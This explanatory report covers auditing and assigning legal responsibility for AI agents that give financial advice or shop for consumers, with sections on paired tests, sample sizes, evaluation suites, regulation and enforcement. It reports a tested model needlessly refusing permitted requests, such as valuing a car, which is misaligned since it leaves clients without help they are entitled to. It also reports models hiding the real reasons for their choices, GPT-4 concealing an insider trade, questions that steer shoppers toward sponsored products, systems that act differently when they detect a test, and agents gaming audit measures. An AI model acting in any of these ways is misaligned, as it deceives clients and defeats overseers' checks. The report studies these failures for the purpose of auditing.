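The US record mainly shows the information exchanged between broker and client. The EU record also includes the reason for a recommendation, which makes it more useful for judging suitability. Neither is enough for an agent. In the US, a broker whose agent runs an account alone might have no employee to name in the record, and the rules do not require it to name the model instead. In the EU, an agent can write a fluent suitability statement for any product on the list, so the statement is weaker evidence than it was when an adviser had to think it through.

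### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a commission mentioned in an agent's instructions could similarly change its choice without appearing in its explanation.

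An agent can also be sincere about its reason for a recommendation and still mislead, because its earlier questions influenced the shopper's answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, its rival is better on another feature, and the two have the same battery life. The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two shoppers both answer "comfort", and the agent recommends the sponsored pair to both. This is the better choice for one of them, but the other cares most about the feature the agent never mentioned, and the rival would have suited her better.

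In 40 test cases, questions designed in this way raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, although the model that made the final choice had no information about which product was sponsored. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's commercial interest but told the model to stay helpful, had no effect. The study is small and its shoppers are simulated, so it shows that the effect is possible but does not measure how often it happens.

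An auditor has to read the agent's questions as well as its final explanation. In the study, a second model checked 20 of the manipulated conversations and found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers in all 20, though five of those shoppers ended up clearly worse off by the study's measure. When the same model checked whether the question had covered the real trade-off, it flagged all 20.

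The agent's stated reason still belongs in the record, because an auditor can check the facts in it. If the agent says it chose the 0.6% fund for its longer track record, the auditor can look up the track records. She has to change that fact and run the agent again to find out whether it determined the choice.

### Paired tests

A paired test consists of two runs that differ in one fact. The first kind changes a fact about the client that should change the agent's action. For example, the tester moves the house purchase from eight months away to ten years away. An agent that recommended a money-market fund in the first run should at least consider shares in the second. If it gives the same answer, it is probably ignoring the date. The tester should choose a difference large enough that any competent adviser would respond to it, and write down the expected change before the run.

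In the second kind, the tester changes the deployer's commission, here by raising it from zero to $90 a year on the 0.6% fund. The agent should still ask the same questions, compare the same funds, describe them in the same way and choose the same one. This test has to run on the deployer's complete system, with the new figure entered where the sales team would enter it. A tester who examines the model alone would miss a commission that influences the agent through a "partner quality score".

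An agent needs to pass both. One that recommends the same fund to everybody would pass the commission test perfectly.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) used paired runs to measure steering by simulated travel agents. One small model, instructed to maximise commission, wrote sales messages for travel packages. Another model played the traveller, reading either the sales message or a plain statement of the price, commission rate and extras, and then rating the package on points such as fit and trust. A fixed formula turned those ratings into a decision to accept or reject.

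Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points. The decision changed in only 13 pairs, and in 12 of them the sales message turned a rejection into an acceptance. If the message had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least that uneven is

2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.3%

so chance is a poor explanation. With a different model as the traveller, only five decisions changed, all in the same direction. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold, so even a perfect split could not have counted as significant. Liu found a significant effect with this model after extending the test to 270 pairs. A deployer that runs a small test and reports "no significant effect" may simply have run too few pairs.

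Liu selected travellers who were close to undecided, so the 7.69 points apply only to them. The two messages also differed in style, so the figure combines the effects of the commission and any sales talk. A deployer's own test should change only the commission.

### Repeated runs, simulated clients and live cases

One pair is weak evidence, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports an experiment in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Identical prompts almost never produced the same list of brands twice.

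The tester therefore has to run each side of the pair many times. Suppose the agent picks the cheaper fund in 48 of 50 runs without the commission and in 39 of 50 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. If the counts were 48 and 46, the tester would need more runs before drawing any conclusion.

Simulated clients make it practical to test an agent over whole conversations. The tester gives a program a private set of facts, such as a plan to buy a house in eight months, and instructs it to reveal each one only if the agent asks. She can then check the recommendation against the facts the agent failed to collect, which she usually can't do with a real client. But simulated clients tend to answer more clearly than people, who may misunderstand financial terms, so these tests are better at detecting when an agent fails to ask than at showing whether it understands the answers.

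Staff should also review two samples of real cases. A random sample lets the deployer estimate how often the agent fails. A targeted sample covers the cases most likely to be bad, such as those where a profile changed just before a trade. Mixing the two would overstate the failure rate. Before reading the agent's reason, reviewers should decide what they would have recommended, since a well-written reason could persuade them.

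The deployer should keep the code and raw results of every test, because a written description is not enough to repeat one. Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsorship experiments from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and ran into three silent implementation failures, none of which the original description had ruled out.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

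(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of the limit. If the agent fails once in the 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Three hundred clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%, or about 10,000 unsuitable trades per million actions. To bring the limit down to 100 per million, the deployer would need about 30,000 clean runs. Software can do that many with simulated clients, but staff who spent five minutes on each case would need 2,500 hours. This is another reason to put dollar limits in ordinary code. A programmer can inspect the code that blocks any order above $2,000, which isn't possible with a model's judgement.

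#### Runs that depend on one another

The calculation assumes independent runs, and test runs rarely are. A tester might reach 300 by running 30 scenarios ten times each. If the agent handles a given scenario the same way every time, the repeats add nothing, and she has only 30 results. The limit is then about 10%, not 1%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate an effective number of runs:

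effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the limit is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures cannot estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs. Liu took a similar precaution by treating each of 88 scenarios as one unit in a second significance test.

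Even different scenarios can be too similar. The headphone study covered six product categories, but all six reused one pattern of strengths and prices, and its author warns against treating them as independent markets. If every scenario in a deployer's test involves a client with a steady salary, even 10,000 scenarios won't show how the agent treats a client who has just lost her job.

Failures among real clients also come in clusters. A wrong price feed or a badly worded instruction can affect thousands of people in one morning, even if the agent's average failure rate is low.

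#### Updates to the model

Test results apply only to the version tested. If the developer updates the model after 150 of the 300 runs, the new version has only 150 clean runs, and the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2%. The earlier runs still give some confidence if the change was small, but it is hard to know in advance whether a change to a language model is small. The deployer should rerun the tests after any change to the model, instructions or tools, and release the new version to a few clients first.

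### Loyal Agent Evals

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers free tests, commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, for several of these duties. Greenwood put the agent's duties into a written contract and the client's limits into an authorisation file, so each test compares what the agent does with a specific promise. Of the 47 scenarios, 40 are about consumers and seven are about businesses. In one, a client wants a 55-inch television for under $800, and the agent would earn a 3% commission on Samsung sales.

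Simple programs check narrow duties, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. A language model then judges whether the reply as a whole was what a loyal agent should have given. In April 2026, Greenwood ran these tests on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The model did almost perfectly on the narrow duties. It passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios, though that check also gave a pass when there was no transaction to confirm. It passed the conflict check in all three scenarios where that check applied, but three passes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

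On the broader standard, the model passed all seven business scenarios but only 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood classifies the seven failures as needless refusals. When asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the agent replied that valuations were outside its authority, although the client had limited only what it could buy. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason. Greenwood thinks the amount of cautionary language about duties made the model decline whenever it was unsure.

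At least one of the seven is debatable. The agent refused to produce a credit report on a named man for a client to give to a bank, but the expected answer was to produce it with care. Many privacy lawyers would prefer the refusal. The score on a broad standard depends on who wrote the expected answers, so an auditor should read those answers first.

The project also corrected an error that other testers could easily make. In a December 2025 run, the conflict check counted scenarios with no conflict as passes, with the note "No compensation detected". The April version marks these scenarios as not applicable and excludes them from the pass rate.

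Greenwood lists further limits. He chose the scenarios to exercise particular duties, so they don't represent what clients normally ask. He tested a model with a prompt, not a working product with tools and memory. The tests don't cover long conversations or attempts to trick the agent, and nobody has measured how much the judging model's scores vary between runs. He also could not fix the exact dated versions of the models through the connection he used. A deployer that licenses a model in the same way could not fill in the seventh item of the record, so it should make access to fixed versions a condition of the contract.

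### The Consumer Finance AI Standard

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, sets out broader expectations in its *Consumer Finance AI Standard*. The standard's nine principles cover security, privacy, transparency, honesty, reliability, client control, loyalty, fairness and "vigor". "Vigor" means that a product should actively pursue the client's interests, for example by telling her that she can dispute a fee.

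Consumer Reports breaks each principle into criteria, and each criterion into indicators. One criterion in *Principle 7*, on loyalty, is that the company manages its conflicts of interest. One indicator of this is a documented inventory of conflicts, which resembles the register of payments. Another is that the company takes no payment that would make the product favour a partner over an equally suitable alternative.

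Several indicators would supply parts of the seven-item record:

- Consumer Reports' *Principle 8* requires tamper-resistant audit trails with the input data, model version, rationale and output.
- Consumer Reports' *Principle 6* requires a log that the client can read almost in real time, with the trigger, amount and outcome of each autonomous action.
- Consumer Reports' *Principle 5* requires a log of all changes to models, code and settings, including which developers made them.
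- Consumer Reports' *Principle 3* requires each recommendation to come with its basis, its limitations and at least one alternative.

The main gap is the list of options considered. An agent could show the client one alternative that makes its own choice look good and leave out the cheapest fund.

The standard also contains paired tests in which the advice should stay the same. The fairness principle calls for invented clients with the same finances but different protected characteristics, such as race or sex, and for significance tests on the results. Under Consumer Reports' *Principle 4*, the substance of the advice should not change with the client's tone or confidence. A tester could have the house buyer ask once nervously and once with great enthusiasm for shares. The agent should recommend the same fund both times, because her enthusiasm doesn't change when she plans to buy the house.

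Other indicators are much harder to audit. For example, a company must show that clients' financial outcomes are its "primary success metrics", but it could define those outcomes in many ways. Although Consumer Reports presents evaluation procedures as part of the standard, Principles 3 to 8 contain criteria and indicators but no sample sizes, pass marks or step-by-step instructions. Two auditors could therefore apply the same indicator and disagree about the result. A deployer that adopts the standard should settle those details before it tests the agent.

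The standard is voluntary, but it covers a risk to clients that a bank's ordinary model checks miss. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* points out that these checks test whether a model is safe for the bank. A model can pass them and still extract as much money as possible from clients. The US banking agencies replaced their guidance on such checks in April 2026. Delicia Hand, who directs Consumer Reports' work on digital markets, notes in *Test AI, Against What?* that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI.

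### The obligations, with a record and a test for each

The earlier obligations on classifying, collecting, checking and controlling conflicts can now each have a test.

| Obligation | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each message and transaction | The case assigned and the client's instruction | Staff classify a random sample without seeing the agent's label |
| Collect the facts the action needs | Each question and answer, with its date and source | A simulated client reveals her house purchase only if asked. The agent should ask or stop |
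| Stay within the mandate | The mandate in force and the result of the check | A client insists on an agent trade $1 above the limit. The software should block it |
| Fit the action to the profile | The profile used and the reason given | Change the client's need. The action should change |
| Look for a better alternative | The options, their costs and the strongest one rejected | Add an identical but cheaper fund. The agent should switch to it |
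| Control the whole series | Turnover and cost-to-equity after each order | Replay the 48 small purchases. The software should suspend trading |
| Refuse its own unsuitable proposals | The warning or question, and her reply | The client accepts the risk of an unsuitable proposal. The agent should still refuse |
| Keep payments out of the advice | The register and the data each step received | Change the commission. Nothing else should change |
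| Retest after each update | The versions of the model, instructions and tools | Run every test above on the new version |

For the mandate and the series, a single failure proves the software has a fault. For obligations that rely on the model's judgement, the deployer needs to run each test many times and set a pass mark beforehand. It might accept two needless questions in 100 conversations, but not two unsuitable trades.

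### The objection that measures get gamed

A deployer that knows how an auditor will measure its agent can improve the score without improving the agent. The confirmation check in Loyal Agent Evals looks for phrases such as "Would you like me to proceed?", which a deployer could add to every message. An agent that refused every request would also pass, because it would have no transactions to confirm. If staff suspend trading at a turnover of 6, a deployer that earns money from trades could aim to keep turnover at 5.9.

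Even a well-intentioned developer that trains a model repeatedly on the same scenarios will raise the model's score on them, whether or not the model gets better at serving clients. If the developer also rewards good explanations, the model may learn to write better explanations for the same choices.

Hand describes a related problem, which is that a test can change the behaviour being tested. Consumer Reports buys the cars it tests anonymously and at full price, and one dealer told its staff that he would have treated the buyer differently had he known the car was for them. Language models, unlike cars, are often good at recognising an evaluation, and researchers have found systems that behave differently when they do. Hand therefore has testers open ordinary accounts, put money in them and use the product as a client would, without the company knowing which accounts are theirs.

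Anonymous accounts produce realistic evidence but not much of it. A tester who wants to pose as the house buyer needs $30,000 and a believable financial history, so she might manage 20 such accounts but not 300. Even if the agent failed in none of the 20, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 14%. Anonymous accounts therefore work best as a check on the larger tests. If an agent fails 1% of simulated cases but staff find problems in 5% of a random sample of live ones, the simulated tests are too easy or the agent has learned to recognise them.

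Auditors can also make the tests harder to game. They can pair measures, such as unsuitable trades and needless refusals, so that an agent that improves one score by being too cautious does worse on the other. They can publish their methods but keep the test scenarios secret, and write new scenarios after the deployer has used the old ones to fix faults. The auditor should also choose the sample of live cases, because a deployer could leave out the worst ones.

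The objection is still partly right. Any fixed list of measures omits something that matters to clients, and a deployer under commercial pressure will tend to find and exploit the omission. But without measures, the auditor would have to rely largely on the deployer's assurance that its agent is loyal, which is easier to fake than a pass on a commission test. A failed test should therefore count as evidence of a breach, but a pass should not be a defence. If a reviewer finds that the 0.6% fund was wrong for the house buyer even though the agent passed every check, the auditor can turn her case into a new test.

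## Assigning responsibility and enforcing the duty

A failed test or a missing record can show that an agent harmed a client, but the client also needs to know who will pay her back. A human adviser's firm usually pays. But an agent may combine one company's model, a second company's application and a brokerage account at a third.

### One harmful trade

Suppose the house buyer's agent puts all $30,000 into a share fund, which falls by 30% before she needs the money. She has $21,000 left, too little for her deposit. A money-market fund paying 4% a year would have earned her about $800 over the eight months, so she would need about $9,800 in compensation to be as well off as she would have been with suitable advice. The deployer is a registered adviser that licenses its model from a developer and sends orders to a separate broker.

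| What went wrong | Evidence | Who should answer to her | Who might share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never asked when she needed the money | No date in the client profile | Deployer | Nobody |
| The agent had the date, but the model ignored it | The profile and the order | Deployer | Developer, if their contract covers the fault |
| A model update made the agent stop asking for dates | The same test run on both versions | Deployer, which should have retested | Developer, especially if it gave no notice |
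| The broker bought the wrong fund | The deployer's order and the broker's trade record | Broker | Deployer, if its order was unclear |
| She gave a false date | The dated question and her answer | Usually nobody, unless the deployer had reason to doubt her | Nobody |

The client can't tell these cases apart. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that consumers may not know whether the firm they are dealing with, the model provider, the platform or their own agent is responsible. The deployer should therefore be the client's single point of contact, compensate her for any failure in its service, and then recover what it can from the developer.

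This is hard on a small deployer whose developer has capped its liability in the contract. But the deployer chose the model, could test it and decided how much money the agent could move, while the client could do none of these things. If the deployer can't afford to pay, it needs insurance before it offers the agent.

### Why regulators look to the firm

Financial regulators already place responsibility first on the firm. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) reminds brokers that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its business, including work it outsources. Albu reports that the UK's FCA likewise holds firms and their senior managers responsible whether they build an AI system or buy it.

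FINRA's report, published on December 9, 2025, was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. A badly designed reward could also lead an agent to optimise for something that hurts investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, restrict what they can do and decide where a person should step in. Its good practices for firms that use outside suppliers include keeping an inventory of software versions and adjusting a supplier's default settings to meet the firm's own obligations.

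The 2027 edition, published on December 7, 2026, is stricter. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

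FINRA's suggestion on access isn't binding, because its annual reports don't create new legal requirements. Taken literally, the suggestion would rule out Robinhood Agents, which exist to trade, but a deployer can address much of the concern with the checkpoint between the model and the market.

Individual supervisors can face charges too. Ashurst's *FINRA Enforcement Signals Higher Bar for Complex Product Supervision Under Reg BI* describes a March 2026 settlement with a firm's principal and chief compliance officer over product recommendations. An AI agent has no career that a sanction could damage, so its deployer should name a person who has the authority to suspend it and who must explain any failure to do so.

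### Whether the developer owes a duty of its own

In the table, the developer pays only if its contract requires it. Lange would have the developer owe duties directly to the user. He argues that a company becomes a fiduciary when it undertakes to act in someone's interest and that person reasonably relies on it, and that a company can make this undertaking through a product's design. A company does so by offering an assistant that seems attentive, invites personal disclosures and stays with a user for months, even if the terms of service deny it.

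Two of the resulting duties, care and candour, would matter to the house buyer. The duty of care would require whoever monitors the system to look for harm that only shows up across many users, such as harm caused by a model that has stopped asking about dates. A developer that could have found the pattern but didn't look would be in breach. The duty of candour would require advance notice of important model changes, so that the deployer has time to retest.

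However, Lange's account gives the client no claim for her $9,800, because he offers it as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a legal remedy for individuals. It also fits a developer with its own long-term users better than one that sells model access to a deployer and has no contact with the client. *AI Agents and the Law* treats it as unresolved whether legal liability for a disloyal agent extends to the company that trained it.

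Wayne Wang, a legal scholar at Berkeley, doubts that AI needs new duties. In *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), he argues that biased advice and excessive trading long predate AI, and that disclosure, supervision and fraud enforcement can deal with them. He points to the SEC's cases against Delphia and Global Predictions, two advisers that made false claims about their use of AI. Those cases show that the SEC can punish such claims, but it didn't have to prove in either that a model had given a client bad advice.

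Wang also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent, made an insider trade and concealed the reason. If that happened at a real firm without any employee knowing, the main US ban on securities fraud would be hard to apply, because it requires intent or recklessness. The care obligation of Regulation Best Interest requires neither, so it suits agents better.

### What enforcement cases show about proof

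#### The first case under Regulation Best Interest

In June 2022, the SEC sued the broker Western International Securities and five of its representatives over sales of L Bonds, a risky, unrated form of debt. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Files First Enforcement Action Alleging Violations of Best Interest Rule* (2022) reports the SEC's allegations that the sellers didn't understand key risks, had no reasonable basis for recommending the bonds to the clients who bought them, and worked under inadequate policies. Western sold more than $13 million of the bonds to clients with lower risk profiles, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *SEC Settles Reg BI Case Against California Broker Dealer* (2024).

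The case took two years to settle. According to the SEC, Western gave up $34,468 in commissions and fees, plus interest, and paid a $160,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Stradley Ronon's *Reg BI Enforcement Cases Accelerate* (2024) reports that each representative also paid a $12,500 penalty and gave up earlier gains. Western and the representatives together paid about $327,000, or 2.5% of the bonds' sale value. Greenberg Traurig's *Reg BI Enforcement Intensifies* puts Western's penalties at over $1.7 million, including a second settlement.

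An auditor of an agent could make the same case with less work by comparing the agent's orders with the deployer's product review and each client's profile. But because Western settled, no court decided how much a broker must know about a product. The Texas Lawbook predicts that defendants will raise the same legal challenges again.

#### Robo-advisers

In June 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over their robo-adviser. They had told clients that the service had no advisory fee and that its large cash holdings came from disciplined portfolio methods. But Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

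Schwab's conflict of interest lay in the design of its portfolios and involved no salesperson's commission. The SEC could prove the conflict because Schwab had calculated the cost to clients and kept the results. Even so, the SEC charged Schwab with misleading clients. It is usually easier to prove that a document is false than to prove that a firm designed a portfolio against its clients' interests.

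Betterment's April 2023 case concerned software that sold clients' losing investments to reduce their tax bills. The company had described how often the software would look for losses, but then changed the frequency from daily to every other day without properly disclosing it. Coding errors also stopped the feature from working for some clients. Clients lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts, an average of at most $160 per account. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty.

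The SEC could prove the failures by comparing Betterment's promises with what its software did. If a language model omits a question about a house purchase, an examiner can't trace the omission to a line of code and would need saved conversations or repeated tests.

#### Later penalties

The SEC has continued to enforce Regulation Best Interest, with at least three actions in 2025 according to National Law Review. One was against a representative who sold L Bonds to ten clients. He paid over $62,000 in gains and interest, plus a $50,000 penalty. In May 2026, the broker David Lerner Associates agreed to pay $201,600, according to InvestmentNews' *David Lerner Associates botches Reg BI compliance, SEC claims* (2026). The firm had recommended fund switches that made clients pay unnecessary upfront charges, according to Vigilant's *$201K Reg BI Enforcement Action* (2026).

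FINRA has been more active, settling roughly 30 cases by mid-2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Firms That Paid Reg BI Fines to SEC in 2024* (2024). In a more recent case, a firm sold clients accounts that included financial planning they already received through other accounts. The firm gave its staff no guidance on recommending these accounts and its supervisors no procedures for checking them. ThinkAdvisor's *Reg BI Cases Keep Increasing* (2026) reports that the firm had to repay nearly $600,000 and was fined $100,000.

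The Lerner and planning cases are easy to prove because an examiner can see that the client paid for something she didn't need. Bad advice that adds no unnecessary charge, like the house buyer's share fund, is harder to prove because the examiner has to judge the client's circumstances. If enforcement focuses on fees, deployers could perfect their fee comparisons and neglect the client profile.

#### Whether the penalties deter

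A firm that cares only about money will compare its gain from a breach, G, with what it expects to pay. If it is caught with probability p, it returns G and pays a penalty F, so the breach stops being profitable when

p(G + F) ≥ G, or p ≥ G / (G + F)

| Firm | Gain returned | Penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, SEC case only | $34,468 | $160,000 | 18% |
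| Schwab | $52 million, including interest | $135 million | 28% |
| David Lerner | $126,500 | $60,000 | 68% |

The calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation, which can exceed the penalty. It also treats the amount Western returned as its whole gain, which is probably an underestimate because that amount covers only five sellers. Still, a penalty of half the gain deters only firms that expect to be caught about two-thirds of the time or more.

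Detection on that scale looks unlikely. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA brought more than 1,300 actions in 2015, over three times as many as in 2025. At the SEC, staff cuts should lead to more off-site, data-driven examinations and fewer referrals to enforcement in some areas, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026). An agent's records could help a smaller staff if examiners can search them remotely, so deployers should keep the records in a common, readable format.

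### How the client gets her money back

A penalty doesn't necessarily reach the client. Regulators can, however, order a firm to repay clients. In January 2026, FINRA ordered Independence Capital to pay $168,680 plus interest, which FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions March 2026* (2026) describes as partial restitution. The SEC can also distribute money it collects, and it arranged for the Schwab and Betterment money to go to affected clients.

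Regulators can also take away a firm's profit. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided that the SEC can do this without proving that investors lost money, as Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026) notes. The decision helps against a disloyal agent whose clients made money. But recovering the profit does little for the house buyer. If the share fund charged 0.75% a year and the deployer received all of it, its profit on her $30,000 over eight months was $150, and returning that would leave her $9,650 short.

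For the rest, she needs her own claim. Regulation Best Interest doesn't give her one, but she can take a US broker to FINRA arbitration and argue that it was negligent or broke its contract. Against an adviser, her options depend largely on the contract and state law. In the UK, she could complain about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. In each case she needs the record of what she told the agent and why it bought the fund, and the deployer holds that record.

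| Part | Assigning responsibility |
|---|---|
| Who | The deployer |
| What | Name one company that answers to the client, compensate her by comparison with a suitable investment, and settle the developer's and broker's shares by contract |
| When | Before launch, and again when a supplier changes |
| Record | The contracts, the person with authority to suspend the agent, each complaint and the calculation of any payment |
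| Failure | A client sent from one company to another, a refusal to give her the record of her own case, or an agent that nobody has authority to stop |

### Whether such duties change advice

Enforcement cases cover only firms that were caught, but two studies of annuities (insurance contracts used for retirement saving) measure how a stricter duty affects a whole market.

Egan, Ge and Tang, in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds. Insurers pay brokers commissions to sell them, and these tend to be higher for more expensive annuities. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and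 insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. A court struck down the rule in 2018, so much of this change came from firms preparing for a duty that never fully took effect.

A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the market. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) has a better comparison group, because courts in only some US states treat brokers as fiduciaries, while registered advisers are fiduciaries everywhere. The paper compares annuity sales on either side of state borders, using the advisers to account for other differences between the states. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 a year on a $100,000 annuity.

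Such a gain could come from better advice, or from compliance costs that drive some brokers out of the market. The researchers found evidence that the duty directly constrained bad advice. That is encouraging for applying the duty to agents, because a deployer could improve an agent's advice without paying to train thousands of people.

The effect of Regulation Best Interest itself is harder to isolate. It took effect in June 2020, during the pandemic, and applied in every state at once, so there was no group of states without it for comparison. State securities regulators who examined brokers in 2021 found many of them working much as they had under the suitability rule.

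FINRA describes firms that copied the regulation into their procedures without explaining how staff should follow it, and firms that didn't keep the client profiles they had collected. Some told staff to record their reasons, then did nothing when one person gave the same reason for very different clients. These failures all suggest that the firms treated the duty as paperwork, though FINRA doesn't report how common the failures are.

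### Australia's checklist

Australia went further than the US or the EU in writing the best-interest duty as a list. Since 2013, section 961B of its Corporations Act has required advisers to act in the client's best interests, and an adviser who can prove that she took seven steps has met the duty:

1. Identify the objectives, finances and needs that the client has disclosed.
2. Identify the subject of the advice and the circumstances relevant to it.
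3. Make reasonable inquiries if the information seems incomplete or inaccurate.
4. Decline to advise without the necessary expertise.
5. Reasonably investigate products that might meet the client's needs.
6. Base all judgements on the client's relevant circumstances.
7. Take any other step that would reasonably be regarded as in the client's best interests.

The first six steps resemble the procedures for collecting facts and checking orders. The seventh leaves open the question the list was supposed to settle, because no adviser can be sure she has taken every other reasonable step.

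In January 2018, Australia's regulator, ASIC, published a review of financial advice given by the country's five largest banking and wealth groups, which also sold their own products. In 75% of the files reviewed, advisers had not shown that they complied with the duty to act in the client's best interests. In 10%, the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off. Outside products made up 79% of the firms' approved lists, but 68% of clients' money went into in-house products.

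The gap between 75% and 10% could mean that most failures were poor record-keeping, or that many clients suffered harm too small to count as significant. The files alone are not enough to tell which, but the product figures support the second reading, since a wide approved list did little to stop money from going into the firm's own products.

Michelle Levy led the Quality of Advice Review for the government. Its final report of December 2022 criticised the safe harbour steps for encouraging advisers to focus on process and write long documents that protected the firm more than they helped the client. Levy recommended a duty to give "good advice", judged by its content, and a best-interests duty for professional advisers without the safe harbour. Consumer groups opposed parts of the plan because it would have let less qualified staff at banks and pension funds give advice under only the "good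 advice" duty, which was a lower standard.

The government said in December 2023 that it would remove the safe harbour. Its draft legislation of March 2025 replaced the long advice document with a shorter record, but left rewriting the duty for a later stage. Shorter documents should make advice cheaper, though they don't change what an adviser gains from recommending an in-house product.

### Conduct, paperwork and the limits of the comparison

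The annuity rule threatened firms with liability for conflicted sales, and insurers responded by changing what they sold. Australia's steps left the large groups in control of both the advice and the products, so an adviser could investigate outside funds, document the work and still recommend her employer's fund. For an agent, a duty is more likely to change conduct if it covers which products the agent can recommend, how it ranks them and how the deployer makes money. The duty must also be backed by evidence that can count against the deployer, such as a record of a cheaper fund the agent rejected.

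FINRA can spot a human adviser who pastes the same reason into every client's file, but a language model can produce 10,000 differently worded reasons for recommending the same fund. An auditor should therefore check how often clients bought the same products.

The studies of human advisers may be a poor guide to AI agents for two other reasons. A broker may change her advice because she fears losing her commission or her licence, but an agent has neither to lose, so a legal duty can work only through the people who design and pay for the agent. The annuity results also come from expensive products with large commissions. Even a perfectly loyal agent choosing between index funds that charge 0.05% and 0.1% could not save clients 0.25 points a year through that choice, though it could by trading less.

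Scale could make an agent either better or worse than the evidence on human advisers suggests. A careless adviser harms only her own clients, but a bad update can harm all of a deployer's clients in a day, and a correction can protect them just as quickly. Deployers can also test a particular control in a way that was never possible with brokers, by sending the same 1,000 simulated clients through the agent with and without it, then comparing the fees those clients pay and how many can't withdraw their money when they need it.

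## Applying the duties to shopping, credit and insurance

Most of what a consumer agent buys will not be an investment, so neither Regulation Best Interest nor MiFID II will cover it. When the house buyer moves in, she may ask her agent for a washing machine, a home insurance policy and a loan to repair the roof. The right choice of each depends on facts about her, just as the right fund for her $30,000 depended on when she needed the money.

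### What a bad match costs

| Purchase | Facts that matter | Harm from a bad match | Nearest rule to suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Width of the space, connections, household size | A machine that doesn't fit, a return fee, high running costs | The seller's warranty that goods suit a purpose it knows about |
| Home insurance | Rebuilding cost, local risks, existing cover, how much of a loss she could pay herself | An insurer that refuses a claim or pays only part of it | The EU's demands-and-needs test |
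| Loan | Income, debts, essential spending, purpose | Payments she can't afford, or too much interest | Creditworthiness checks |

In nearly every US state, a seller implicitly warrants that goods suit a buyer's particular purpose if it has reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer is relying on its choice. A buyer who tells a shop assistant that her laundry cupboard is 24 inches wide may have a claim if he picks a 27-inch washing machine. If she tells only her AI agent, the seller never learns about the cupboard, so the warranty probably won't help her. Sellers can usually disclaim the warranty anyway.

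Insurance sellers have a stronger duty under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive. Even if they give no advice, they must find out the client's demands and needs and propose only policies consistent with them. If they do advise, they must also explain why a policy would best meet the client's needs. The directive covers comparison websites that lead to a purchase, so an agent that only ranks policies could owe this duty, whereas one that only ranks funds is usually not subject to the suitability test. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo reports in *Consumer Agents* (2026) that most US insurance brokers must now act with "reasonable care, skill, and diligence".

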